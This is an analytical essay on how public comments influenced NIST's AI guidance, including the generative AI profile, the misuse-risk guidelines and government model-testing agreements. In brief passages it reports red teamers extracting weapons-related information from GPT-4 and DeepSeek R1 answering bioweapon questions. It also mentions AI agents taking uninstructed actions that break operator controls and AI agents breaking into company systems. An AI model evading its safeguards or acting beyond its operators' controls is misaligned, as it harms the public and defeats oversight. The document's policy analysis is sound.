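NIST probably refused the extension because of the executive order's timetable. Sixty more days would have moved the deadline to 2 April, leaving NIST under four weeks to read and use the replies before it posted its drafts on 29 April. Even with the original deadline, it had 12 weeks for 242 entries, which could have totalled about 6,000 pages under the 25-page limit.

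AI changes so quickly that publishing the drafts later could have made them less useful. OpenAI's study was new when NIST received it, but it concerned GPT-4, which is now long out of date. If people take two years to agree on what such a result means, it may no longer matter when they finish. However, the White House chose the 270-day limit, which left NIST with fewer rounds of comment. The risk framework had gone through a concept paper and two drafts, while the generative AI companion had one draft, with comments due in just under five weeks.

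Short deadlines are harder for some respondents than for others. Microsoft produced 27 recommendations in the time available, while the Chamber's reply consists largely of general principles. The Chamber is a large organisation, but it has to speak for many industries at once, which can be slow. Smaller groups have fewer people to do the writing. *Comments on Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) came from OpenPolicy, a company that helps firms of all sizes engage with policymakers. OpenPolicy has a commercial interest in the problem, but the demand for its services suggests that taking part is difficult.

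Data & Society also wanted participation to go beyond an open docket. It recommended panels, workshops, surveys and crowdsourced audits, which reach people who have never heard of the Federal Register. These would take far more staff time than posting a notice, and Axios described NIST as already overburdened and badly in need of money. The institute's seven recommendations don't include a way to settle disputes, so if the nurse and the engineer disagree about an acceptable error rate, someone at NIST still has to decide.

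Broad input is useful for questions about what can go wrong, because one informed reply can reveal a harm that everyone else missed. It is less useful for narrow technical questions, such as how to check whether test questions have leaked into training data, where another hundred comments may add little. NIST put both kinds of question in the same notice with the same deadline. It would have used people's time better by allowing longer for the questions about harm and holding small expert workshops for the technical ones.

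### The drafts of April and the texts of July

On 29 April 2024 NIST released four drafts. According to NIST (2024), replies to the RFI informed three of them: the generative AI profile (the new companion), the plan for global engagement on standards and the report on synthetic content. A separate workshop informed the fourth, on secure software development. Comments on all four were due on 2 June.

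On 26 July, 270 days after the order, NIST issued three final texts and one new draft, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *NIST Issues AI Risk Management Guidance*. The profile and the global plan were among the final texts.

The profile's clearest matches are with a letter that SIIA (2024) sent on 2 June. The table compares SIIA's requests with NIST's April draft, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), and with the final version, which NIST published under the same title.

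| SIIA's request | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the risks to the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI | Twelve risks in a list of their own | Twelve risks, each linked to the relevant characteristics |
| Clarify which models the profile covers | "generative dual-use foundation models" | "generative foundation models" |
| Let organisations adapt their work to the type of system | Advice to consider where and how risks appear | A new passage on tailoring measurement to a system's architecture, training, access and use |
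| Stop treating so many actions as a required minimum | "Actions", with more than 315 marked "foundational" by SIIA's count | "Suggested actions", in a section of 35 pages instead of about 52 |

The passage on types of system is the best evidence that someone at NIST used SIIA's letter or a similar one. SIIA had listed "architecture", "training mechanism" and "training libraries" among the features that affect risk, and NIST's new list includes architecture and "training mechanisms and libraries". As with ITI's phrases in the risk framework, another commenter could have suggested the same words.

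The shorter list of actions is weaker evidence, because NIST had already asked in April whether it should combine or condense some of them and may have planned to cut the section anyway. SIIA also got less than it wanted on the list of risks. It had hoped NIST would fold the risks into the framework's existing categories so that it would not have to keep updating a separate list. NIST linked the risks to those categories but kept the separate list.

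In its letter, SIIA also opposed some disclosure by companies. One action in the April draft recommended sharing data "publicly or privately" so that others could reproduce results. SIIA objected that this could create security risks and expose intellectual property. It also wanted NIST to present audits as suggestions because auditing methods were still immature. The section's July title, "Suggested Actions to Manage GAI Risks", presents every action in the section as a suggestion.

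OpenAI's request for a baseline is harder to trace. The April draft's passage on weapons already used research by others to compare chatbots with search engines, so NIST did not need OpenAI to suggest the idea. In July NIST added a link to OpenAI's study and removed an account of how red teamers had got GPT-4 to give general information on unconventional weapons. It also added that the danger depends on what barriers attackers face and whether access to information is one of them. That fits OpenAI's warning that nobody knew how much extra information would significantly raise the risk. But OpenAI had made both points in February and neither appeared in the April passage, so a later comment or NIST's own reading may have prompted the change.

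Data & Society had asked NIST to define harm broadly. The July text covers effects on labour markets, creative work and the environment, but so did the April draft. In the July introduction, NIST added a limit that restricts the profile to risks with existing evidence and leaves out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. This makes the guidance easier to defend but less helpful to a company preparing for a danger that nobody has demonstrated yet.

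NIST rarely credited commenters for a particular point, but it did so in a footnote on the word "hallucination", the popular term for false statements by a chatbot. In April NIST stated as its own view that the word wrongly attributes human qualities to software, but in July it credited that observation to "some commenters".

Another small edit to the introduction bears on Data & Society's argument. In April NIST described the public working group behind the profile as "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative". In July it dropped "consensus-driven" and kept the rest, without giving a reason. The shorter description is more accurate if the group gave advice and NIST's staff made the decisions.

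### The plan for global standards

Companies' requests for international alignment reveal little about their influence, because the order had already directed the government to plan for such alignment. The RFI said the plan should promote cooperation on consensus standards and follow both the risk framework and the national standards strategy.

Replies could still affect how NIST did this work. Microsoft wanted NIST to improve existing standards before starting new ones, to work with industry consortia as well as formal international bodies, and to prefer international standards to national ones. The Chamber wanted NIST to help bring industry-supported standards to the international bodies. Data & Society asked NIST to pay attention to languages other than English and to treat the interests of poorer countries as equally relevant. These aims can conflict, since a consortium of companies may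 be quick and technically strong but have few members from poorer countries.

SIIA had fewer objections to the draft plan than to the profile, and it "strongly" supported the plan. BSA, Business Roundtable and other industry groups also sent NIST comments on the plan, as did Control AI and Conjecture.

### After Trump revoked the order

The order had opponents from the start. *Federal AI Action The First Step Toward NIST Guidance on AI Development*, from the think tank American Action Forum, reported that Republican lawmakers and groups linked to the technology industry thought it centralised power and could harm investment. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and Stanford HAI, a university institute, closed its tracker of agencies' progress under it.

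Revoking the order ended its instructions to agencies but did not withdraw guidance NIST had already published. NIST still has the profile (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) on its website and updated the page on 8 April 2026.

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy opened a new consultation, asking for comments on an AI Action Plan by 15 March, according to Mintz's *Trump Administration Seeks Public Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025). That gave people 37 days, six fewer than the period the Chamber had called too short. The aim was now to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Just Security named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Business Roundtable and the Center for Democracy & Technology among those who replied, and all five had written to NIST in 2024.

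Under the resulting plan, NIST was to remove misinformation, DEI and climate change from the risk framework. Two of the profile's twelve risks, information integrity and environmental impacts, are closely related to these topics. NIST's notice about the revision mentions only the framework, so it is unclear whether the profile will have to change too.

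## The guidelines on misuse of foundation models, 2024 to 2025

Along with the final texts of 26 July 2024, NIST released one new draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024). NIST's testing centre, then still called the US AI Safety Institute, wrote the draft. It is about the risk that people will deliberately use a company's AI model to cause harm, for example by developing a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or making sexual images of real people without their consent.

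Developers train a foundation model on a broad range of data, so people can use it for many purposes. Under the definition NIST took from President Biden's order, a "dual-use" foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and is good, or could easily become good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The guidelines don't cover bias, false statements or accidents. They mainly address the companies that train dual-use models, and they cover sensitive decisions, including whether to release a model.

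### From threat profile to release

NIST set out seven objectives for companies whose models might be misused, for example to help someone make a biological weapon. Under the first, a company planning a model writes a "threat profile" that describes who might misuse it, for what task and with which of its abilities. The company estimates how much harm could follow, and how much the model would help compared with tools those people already have. To predict what the unfinished model will be able to do, the company looks at similar models that already exist.

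The second objective is for the company to decide what level of risk it considers unacceptable for each threat profile and plan how to stay below it. The third is to manage the risk of theft, because anyone who has a model's weights (its learned parameters) can run it without the developer's supervision. If a model is safe only while it stays secret, NIST recommended not developing it until the company has dealt with the risk of theft.

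The company then tests the model, starting with cheap automated tests if it wishes and moving to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Because making a real weapon would be too dangerous, testers can use a safe task that needs similar skills. NIST also recommended red teams of experts independent of the developer. If a real attacker would have more time or money than the red team, the company should allow for that when it interprets the results.

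Under the fifth objective, the company releases the model only if the risk is within its own tolerance, and otherwise changes, delays or cancels the release. After release, it watches for misuse, pays people who find flaws and promises not to sue researchers who report them in good faith. The last objective is transparency through regular public reports and more detailed disclosures to independent recipients who could expose the company's failings.

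NIST admitted that the science behind the guidelines is immature. A high score on a biology test does not show that a model would help a real attacker, who may also need equipment and materials. Testers also lack good ways to judge safeguards under real conditions. NIST called each objective "an aspirational outcome" and accepted that companies might reach it by other means.

### What industry wanted changed

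Comments were due on 9 September 2024. More than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society sent feedback, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

The draft drew on documents that the largest developers had already published. In its endnotes, NIST cited the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind on threat profiles. On what to disclose, it cited Anthropic's report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's on GPT-4. Companies that already worked this way would have found much of the draft familiar. The largest developers also took a joint position on one of the main disputes. Five days after the draft, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published advice on safety tests, recommending that testers often consider "marginal risk", the risk a system adds to what other tools already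 make possible. OpenAI had given NIST much the same advice in February.

SIIA (2024) objected that NIST was recommending practices for which no technical guidance existed. It asked NIST to write guidance for each practice or, where that was not possible, to label the practice "aspirational". SIIA wanted the label because a state could make a recommendation legally binding even if nobody could carry it out.

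SIIA also thought NIST treated foundation models as too uniform. It reused much of the list of technical features from its June letter on the generative AI profile, and argued that such features affect how well a developer can foresee misuse. In an article for the association, Abbate and Lekas, who had signed the letter, suggested using marginal risk to distinguish widely open models from more controlled ones.

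SIIA wanted NIST to work closely with Task Force 5.1 of its AI consortium before finishing the text. The task force included at least one member from outside industry, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit that wanted developers of the most capable models to do more.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) supported documenting how companies manage misuse, but it asked NIST to make clear that companies don't have to publish the documents. SIIA worried that disclosures could be a "roadmap for malicious behavior" and expose companies to lawsuits. The draft already advised companies to withhold details that would endanger the public or make safeguards ineffective, which weakened the first objection. The concern about lawsuits was harder to answer, because a report that accurately describes a model's weaknesses could become evidence against the company.

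The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made four requests in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It wanted an incident reporting mechanism to track misuse after release, though NIST had already recommended sending verified reports to AI incident databases. It also wanted NIST to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, to write guidelines that suit both open and closed models, and to address systems of several AI agents, where misuse of one can spread to others.

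### The case for open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model through a website or an interface for programmers (an API). Only the developer of a closed model can monitor what users do or withdraw the model.

Much of the first draft assumed that kind of control. Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* criticised this assumption and said the practices would burden everyone except a few very large companies. Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, wanted NIST to define "gradients of access", from a chat window to a full download, and to list the risks at each step. A research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024) complained that NIST had treated open-source AI as "something of an inconvenient afterthought".

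The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, commented on each objective in the draft. It pointed out that theft is hardly a risk for a model its developer gives away. It accepted that open developers should test their models with red teams before release and collect reports of problems afterwards, but said they could not control what others did with the model. The coalition noted that its response did not necessarily reflect the views of any one member.

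Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, called the guidance "inherently hostile" to open models and proposed two separate documents, one for open developers and one for closed. TechFreedom is a technology policy think tank. Jung's main evidence was a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. The report came out four days after NIST's draft. In it, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out ever doing so. It recommended weighing the risks and benefits that open models add, compared with closed models and other technologies. SIIA, the Chamber and the AI Alliance cited the same report, so several commenters were telling NIST that it had contradicted NTIA.

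Some of this criticism was overstated. Jung wrote that NIST mentioned weighing benefits only in a note on the last page, but NIST also recommended weighing them when a company sets its risk thresholds, and it included the comparison with "alternative resources" in its advice on threat profiles. Still, Jung was right that open developers cannot follow NIST's suggestion to "roll back" a model as a safeguard once thousands of people have downloaded it.

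### What safety researchers wanted

Schuett, Williams and colleagues, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, agreed with industry in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that the guidance should be proportionate. They estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, trained in the usual way. They thought few of these, if any, posed serious risks, but a cautious company might be unsure and follow every practice anyway. They suggested stating that the guidance probably covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and probably did not cover models that handle only images. Developers of less capable models could then follow a lighter version.

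For the most capable models, they wanted more than NIST had proposed. Each developer would adopt a safety framework, which is a policy for keeping risks at an acceptable level. Before release, it would also prepare a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They also wanted fuller transparency reports, direct reporting of some information to the government, and advice on monitoring AI agents.

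METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked for more guidance on robust safeguards and on "capability elicitation", or getting a model to perform as well as it can during a test. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP, 2024), an advocacy group, praised the risk thresholds and asked NIST to clarify who the documentation was for and when each practice applied. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* similarly recommended ordering the objectives by a model's life cycle.

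CAIP also wanted guidance on misalignment, where the danger comes from the AI system's own behaviour rather than from a malicious user. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted this too, in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Researchers at Stanford HAI (2024) and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) broadly supported the draft.

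### The two drafts compared

NIST released the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025. It kept seven objectives but rewrote most of them. The table shows four of the main differences.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Who had asked for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Other parties "are not the focus" | A new section with roles for eight groups | SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, AI Alliance, Schuett and colleagues |
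| Open models | Advice on when to make weights available | Advice to release a model in stages, and more allowance for different kinds of release | AI Alliance, Mozilla, Jung, Center for Data Innovation, Schuett and colleagues |
| Existing tools | A comparison within one practice | The whole document applies to "marginal risk" | SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, AI Alliance, Jung |
| Disclosure | Details go to independent recipients who can hold the company to account | Details go to other companies in the supply chain, "as appropriate" | For more caution: SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce. For more disclosure: Schuett and colleagues |

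### Roles along the supply chain

The AI Alliance wanted NIST either to cover everyone who handles a model or to ask less of its developer. It argued that a developer cannot foresee every use of a model. One customer might use a text-summarising model for restaurant menus, for example, and another for reports of terrorist threats. Schuett and colleagues also wanted NIST to cover more companies, but they wanted developers to take additional steps against misuse further down the chain.

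In the new section, NIST suggested that cloud companies help protect model weights, that sites hosting models watch for misuse, and that app stores set terms of service against it. The section also covers companies that adapt or deploy models, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies and the public. Industry and safety researchers had both asked for something like this, so the change can't be attributed to either group alone.

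NIST did not shorten developers' list of objectives in return, but it did describe their position differently. In the first draft, NIST wrote that developers "contribute most to determining" a model's capabilities, safeguards and availability, while in the second it wrote that they have "the most insight" into its design and may share responsibility with others. NIST also added that practices may vary with a developer's size and resources, which fits requests from Mozilla and from Schuett and colleagues.

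Two smaller additions are easier to trace to the GovAI researchers. They had suggested mentioning physical security as well as cybersecurity, and NIST added it to the planning objective. They had also asked NIST to draw on the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. In the second draft, NIST suggested aligning transparency reports with both. SIIA and the AI Alliance had also asked for harmonisation, but neither named those documents.

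### Changes for open models

NIST renamed the third objective "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)". The AI Alliance had asked it to clarify that secrecy matters only for some models. But the first draft had already limited the advice to cases where preventing theft was "necessary to manage misuse risk", so the new name mainly made that condition more prominent.

NIST made a more substantial addition for models whose weights are already public. It recommended a "feedback mechanism" to learn of misuse, and working with hosting sites to counter versions that people distribute to increase misuse. The feedback mechanism is one of the closer matches with the AI Alliance's letter, which had proposed "output feedback mechanisms" for open developers.

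NIST also suggested offering a model through an API first, to learn about its effects, and releasing the weights later. SIIA had listed staged release among possible safeguards in comments to NTIA, and later quoted those comments to NIST. Staged release is workable for a company that intends to publish its weights eventually, but much less so for a group of volunteers with no money to run an API.

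The open-model groups did not get everything they wanted. NIST did not adopt Jung's proposal to split the guidelines in two, or set out Mozilla's gradients of access. The objectives still do not discuss the benefits of open models, which the AI Alliance had wanted NIST to recognise. NIST also kept its warning that a developer can do little to take a model back once its weights are widely available. The AI Alliance nevertheless wrote that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations".

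### Risk measured against existing tools

In the second draft's scope section, NIST said that the document applies to the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces (i.e., the marginal risk)". It also told companies to take account of tools that attackers already have, including existing models. In its list of revisions, NIST said it had "further clarified" the importance of marginal risk. This description is fair because the first draft already contained the comparison, but moving it to the scope section gives it much more weight.

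Industry and the open-model groups pressed hardest for this change, but they may not have caused it. NTIA had already adopted the same approach, and NIST had its own reasons to be consistent with another part of the Commerce Department. NTIA's test weighed added risks against added benefits, but NIST included only the added risks in its definition.

The marginal approach makes sense because withholding a new model prevents little harm if a free one already gives an attacker the same help. But choosing a baseline is difficult. If each developer compares its new model with the latest one on the market, each increase in danger can look small even when the total is large. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine and textbooks, avoids that problem but could lead a company to withhold a model that adds nothing to what others offer. NIST did not choose between these baselines.

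### What developers should disclose

In the first draft, NIST recommended that companies give details of their risk management to people "effectively independent" of the model's development and release, who could hold the company to account, for instance by making its failings public. In the second draft, NIST replaced this with a recommendation that companies share the details, "as appropriate", with other developers and businesses in the supply chain to advance the science of AI safety.

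NIST also expanded its description of documentation, which in July 2024 was information that a company could share with the public or with selected parties. The January 2025 version added that documentation could be for "internal record-keeping" and that a company might share sensitive details only with national security authorities. It also added an item labeled "For internal use", a summary of possible deficiencies in a company's risk management.

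These revisions fit the Chamber's request to clarify that documents need not be public, and SIIA's concern about helping attackers. Because Schuett and colleagues had wanted more disclosure, including to the government, the revisions are better evidence of industry's influence than the changes that every side wanted, but the evidence is incomplete. Neither association had asked NIST to remove the independent recipients, and disclosure is not among the five key updates that NIST listed, so NIST's reason is unknown. SIIA had also objected to the wording on what to withhold from public reports, and NIST left that wording almost unchanged.

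NIST broadened the public reports to include tests carried out after release and plans for improving safety and security, which is the direction Schuett and colleagues wanted. Overall, the public gets more information about what a company does, but no outsider has a clear role in checking it. NIST also added other developers to the possible recipients of misuse reports but removed the word "hazards" from the practice's title, although Schuett and colleagues had asked for broader reporting of both incidents and hazards.

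### When to hold a model back

NIST also softened its advice on risky models. The first draft advised companies to identify an unacceptable level of risk for each threat profile. The second advises them to match a model's expected capabilities to suitable safeguards and consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". If safeguards are not enough, companies decide whether to modify or delay the release. The second draft drops the word "canceled" and the suggestion that it may be appropriate to "not develop the model at all". NIST kept its advice to halt development if the risk of unauthorised access rises.

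Jung had quoted the passage about cancelling as an example of hostility to open models, and SIIA had argued that developers would find the release objective extremely difficult to meet. But Schuett and colleagues had also wanted NIST to rely less on risk thresholds. They preferred to include thresholds based on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, which is close to the new approach. They had not asked NIST to remove cancellation, and a company can use capability thresholds and still cancel a release. The removal therefore looks more like a response to the draft's critics, though NIST did not explain it.

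SIIA had less success in asking NIST to label unproven practices "aspirational". NIST did not do so, and it removed the word from its definition of an objective, which became "a target outcome". It did put the substance of SIIA's caveat in a footnote, where it acknowledged that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science and that the practices may only help companies move towards them. NIST did not add SIIA's list of technical features to the objectives.

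NIST expanded its guidance on testing. It added an appendix on types of test and what each can show, and two long appendices applying the guidelines to chemical and biological weapons and to cyberattacks. It also recommended elicitation, which means maximising a model's performance during tests by adjusting prompts, adding software or training it further. The first draft had referred only to systems "reasonably optimized" for the task. This change fits METR's request for more on elicitation, and the appendices fit SIIA's more general request for technical guidance.

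### The second round and the unfinished text

Comments on the second draft were due by 15 March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology, or IST (2025), sent a letter the day before the deadline. The Center for Democracy & Technology, or CDT (2025), a civil liberties group, also replied.

CAIP's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed "several changes aligned with our earlier feedback". One example was more detail on timing across a model's life cycle, which NIST had added partly through a diagram linking the objectives to stages of that cycle. IAPS had asked for a similar arrangement, so CAIP was right to say the changes aligned with its advice rather than resulted from it.

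CAIP made five new requests, some of which would have restored or extended parts of the first draft. It wanted companies to decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it, since a company that already knows its results may be tempted to choose a threshold it can pass. It asked NIST to say which documents companies should share beyond their public reports, and to include security incidents as well as confirmed misuse in incident reporting. It also wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith. Its fifth request, close to what Mozilla had wanted in the first round, was for examples of release strategies at different levels of access and openness. CAIP also repeated its call for guidance on misalignment, because NIST had again limited the document to misuse.

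NIST appears not to have published a final version. Its page on the guidelines lists the second draft as the latest, and a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still called it a draft. The change of government probably contributed to the delay. NIST had based the guidelines partly on Biden's order, from which it took the definition of the models they cover, and President Trump revoked the order five days after the second draft came out. The law that established NIST's wider work on AI still supports the guidelines, but NIST would at least have to rewrite the introduction and decide whether to keep the definition.

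## The government's AI testing institute: funding, access and membership

The misuse guidelines stalled, but the centre that wrote them went on testing companies' models under a new name. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Companies began making requests about the centre itself before it was created.

### Anthropic's budget request

In April 2023 Anthropic asked the House and Senate subcommittees that handle NIST's budget to increase it. Anthropic's short paper, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), recommends about 22 more posts for NIST's AI programmes and $15 million more than in fiscal year 2023, enough to double the staff.

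NIST had already asked for an estimated 11 of the 22 posts and, in its latest budget submission, $5 million of the $15 million. Anthropic was therefore proposing to add about 11 posts and $10 million to NIST's request.

Anthropic reviewed NIST's budget submissions for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. It found that Congress had last met the agency's AI requests in full in the 2020 round, which led to 12 new posts at the start of 2021. Staffing levelled off from early 2022. The increases NIST requested also shrank, from $25 million for 2021 to $5 million for 2024. Anthropic warned that the figures were approximate, because in some years NIST's budget combines AI with other programmes.

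Anthropic wanted a bigger NIST mainly because nobody could measure the new language models well. Harmful behaviour could emerge unpredictably and come to light only after release. With more staff, NIST could catalogue existing tests, check whether they were valid, design better ones and write disclosure standards for developers. Anthropic's most ambitious idea was a "voluntary, centrally run testbed", where developers could look for risks before releasing a model and compare it with the best available. It took the idea from NIST's long-running tests of face recognition software.

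A voluntary testbed would have imposed no obligations, and it suited Anthropic, which presents itself as careful about safety. But it would also have put the company's models through tests that others had designed. The request did not solve NIST's funding problems, since Axios still described the agency as overburdened in early 2024.

### AISI and the first agreements

AISI grew out of President Biden's executive order of October 2023. That December, leading members of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST's director about AISI's plans to fund AI safety research at outside organisations. They were concerned that NIST had not publicly announced a competition for the money, and wanted the research to meet the same scientific standards as other federally funded work. Data & Society cited this letter in its reply to the 2024 RFI. The lawmakers wanted a transparent process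 for grants, much as companies did for drafts.

On 29 August 2024, AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on methods for evaluating and reducing risks. AISI also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements are memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding.

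NIST announced only this outline. It did not say how long before a release the testers would get a model, whether they could publish their findings, or what a company would do if the testers found something dangerous. The timing matters because testers can influence a release if they have the model for two months, but probably not if they have it for three days.

Like the testbed Anthropic had proposed 16 months earlier, the agreements are voluntary and meant to catch problems before release. This similarity is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because NIST linked the agreements to Biden's order and to promises that leading developers had made to the White House. A central testbed could also have run the same tests on every company's models and made them easy to compare, whereas AISI made a separate agreement with each developer.

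### The consortium's members and its closed proceedings

NIST's AI consortium let a much larger group take part. It launched in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280, according to FedScoop, which also found that NIST had published nothing about the consortium's meetings or results.

On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and called for new members. The consortium now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, and its aims include promoting AI developed in the US. Some earlier work continues. The consortium has groups working on zero drafts of standards, evaluation methods, and templates for documenting models and data. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

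Any organisation, including a foreign one, may apply to join the consortium if it can contribute expertise, products, data or models. NIST chooses among complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. Individuals cannot join, though they sent about a third of the entries in the 2024 docket of comments on NIST's work. Members' employees can take part only if the organisation's research agreement with NIST names them.

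The agreement also restricts what members may say publicly. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* provides a paragraph that members may use to describe their involvement and adds, "Any further public statements should not be made." Members can share NIST's announcements on social media but must send draft op-eds to NIST for clearance. NIST says it gives the complete list of the consortium's activities, with goals and outcomes, only to members.

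Some of this secrecy is justified. Companies may be more willing to share private data with a closed group than to put it in a public docket. NIST also has to stop members from using its name to advertise products. But NIST could protect trade secrets and still publish agendas, attendance and a summary of each task group's conclusions.

Outsiders cannot currently trace a company's request through the consortium's work, although they can trace one through the drafts of the risk framework. This will matter more once the zero drafts reach private standards organisations, because companies may influence the same text twice, first in the consortium and later as voting members. There would be no public record of what they requested in the consortium or of NIST's reasons for its decisions there.

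NIST said that members of the consortium's Task Group 8 had contributed feedback on ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The testing centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the practices on 16 October 2026. The practices cover cases in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls.

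That credit does not identify the members or their suggestions, but the resulting text is fairly demanding. The agencies want developers to resume training after an incident only if senior leaders accept the risk, and to inform the public early "where appropriate". They also want developers to work with independent auditors, so any attempt by companies in the group to keep outside scrutiny out of the text failed.

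### What companies wanted from the AI Action Plan

When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in February 2025, AISI's future was uncertain. President Trump had revoked the order that led to its creation, and Congress had never written the institute into law.

Anthropic (2025) asked the government to preserve AISI and build on the institute's agreements with developers. It wanted NIST to work with developers, the intelligence agencies and the departments of defence and homeland security to create national security tests for powerful models. It also asked for classified computing facilities for the testers and a team with expertise in both AI and national security.

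Anthropic cited its newest model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as evidence. It had found in internal tests that the model was better than earlier ones at some tasks involved in developing biological weapons, and had confirmed this in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. Anthropic had also tested DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, which answered most questions about biological weapons even when the malicious purpose was obvious. An agreement with American developers would not help with a model like that, so the government needed to be able to run tests itself.

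OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, possibly through a "reimagined" AISI that would serve as a single "front door" for developers. Companies that gave access to their models would get relief from state AI laws in return. Google asked the Commerce Department to build on its role in international technical standards, and wanted government and industry to jointly develop protocols for national security risks.

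The table compares Anthropic's requests with what the government had done by late 2026.

| Anthropic's position in March 2025 | The government's later action |
|---|---|
| Keep AISI and build on its agreements | Renamed AISI but kept its main role, and signed agreements with three more companies |
| Develop national security tests with developers | Put CAISI in charge of such tests in the Action Plan |
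| Give testers classified computing facilities | Made agreements that allow testing in classified environments |
| Have NIST write security standards for the facilities that train and run AI | Published a draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239 |
| Require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence shows they exist | Kept testing voluntary |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the June 2025 renaming as a break with the past and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, but the centre's duties changed much less than he suggested. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* called its primary role "more or less the same", with continued testing, voluntary agreements and guidance. It remained industry's main point of contact in government, which is close to what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI can't take much of the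 credit, though, because AISI had already played that role and Microsoft had asked in 2024 for better coordination of government testing.

The Action Plan followed in July 2025. It ordered the revision of the risk framework, gave CAISI the lead in assessing models for national security risks and a role in a wider "AI evaluations ecosystem", and recommended using the consortium to develop a science of AI measurement. Anthropic wrote that the plan reflected many of the company's recommendations.

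It is unclear whether Anthropic's letter changed the government's approach to testing, since the White House had received more than 10,000 comments and had its own interest in knowing what American and Chinese models could do. The government did not adopt Anthropic's proposal that it should eventually be able to require developers, including Anthropic, to run tests. OpenAI did not get immunity from state laws, at least not before those of Texas and California took effect in January 2026.

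### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions. A spokesperson described them as "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail than the 2024 announcement. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, and some of the 40 evaluations involved unreleased advanced models. NIST again did not say how long testers get or what happens after a bad result. The agreements are meant to drive "voluntary product improvements", so the developer presumably decides how to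 respond to a bad result.

Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that rigorous testing was "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. The companies may also have wanted to avoid mandatory review, since those that already cooperate can argue that they don't need it. A day earlier, news had broken that the administration was considering an executive order on reviewing models before release. But agreements like these take time to negotiate, so the news alone probably did not produce them.

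### The White House takes a larger part

A second system of voluntary testing soon appeared alongside the agreements. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finished a framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework covers models' hacking abilities and came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). NIST's centre plays a role in the framework.

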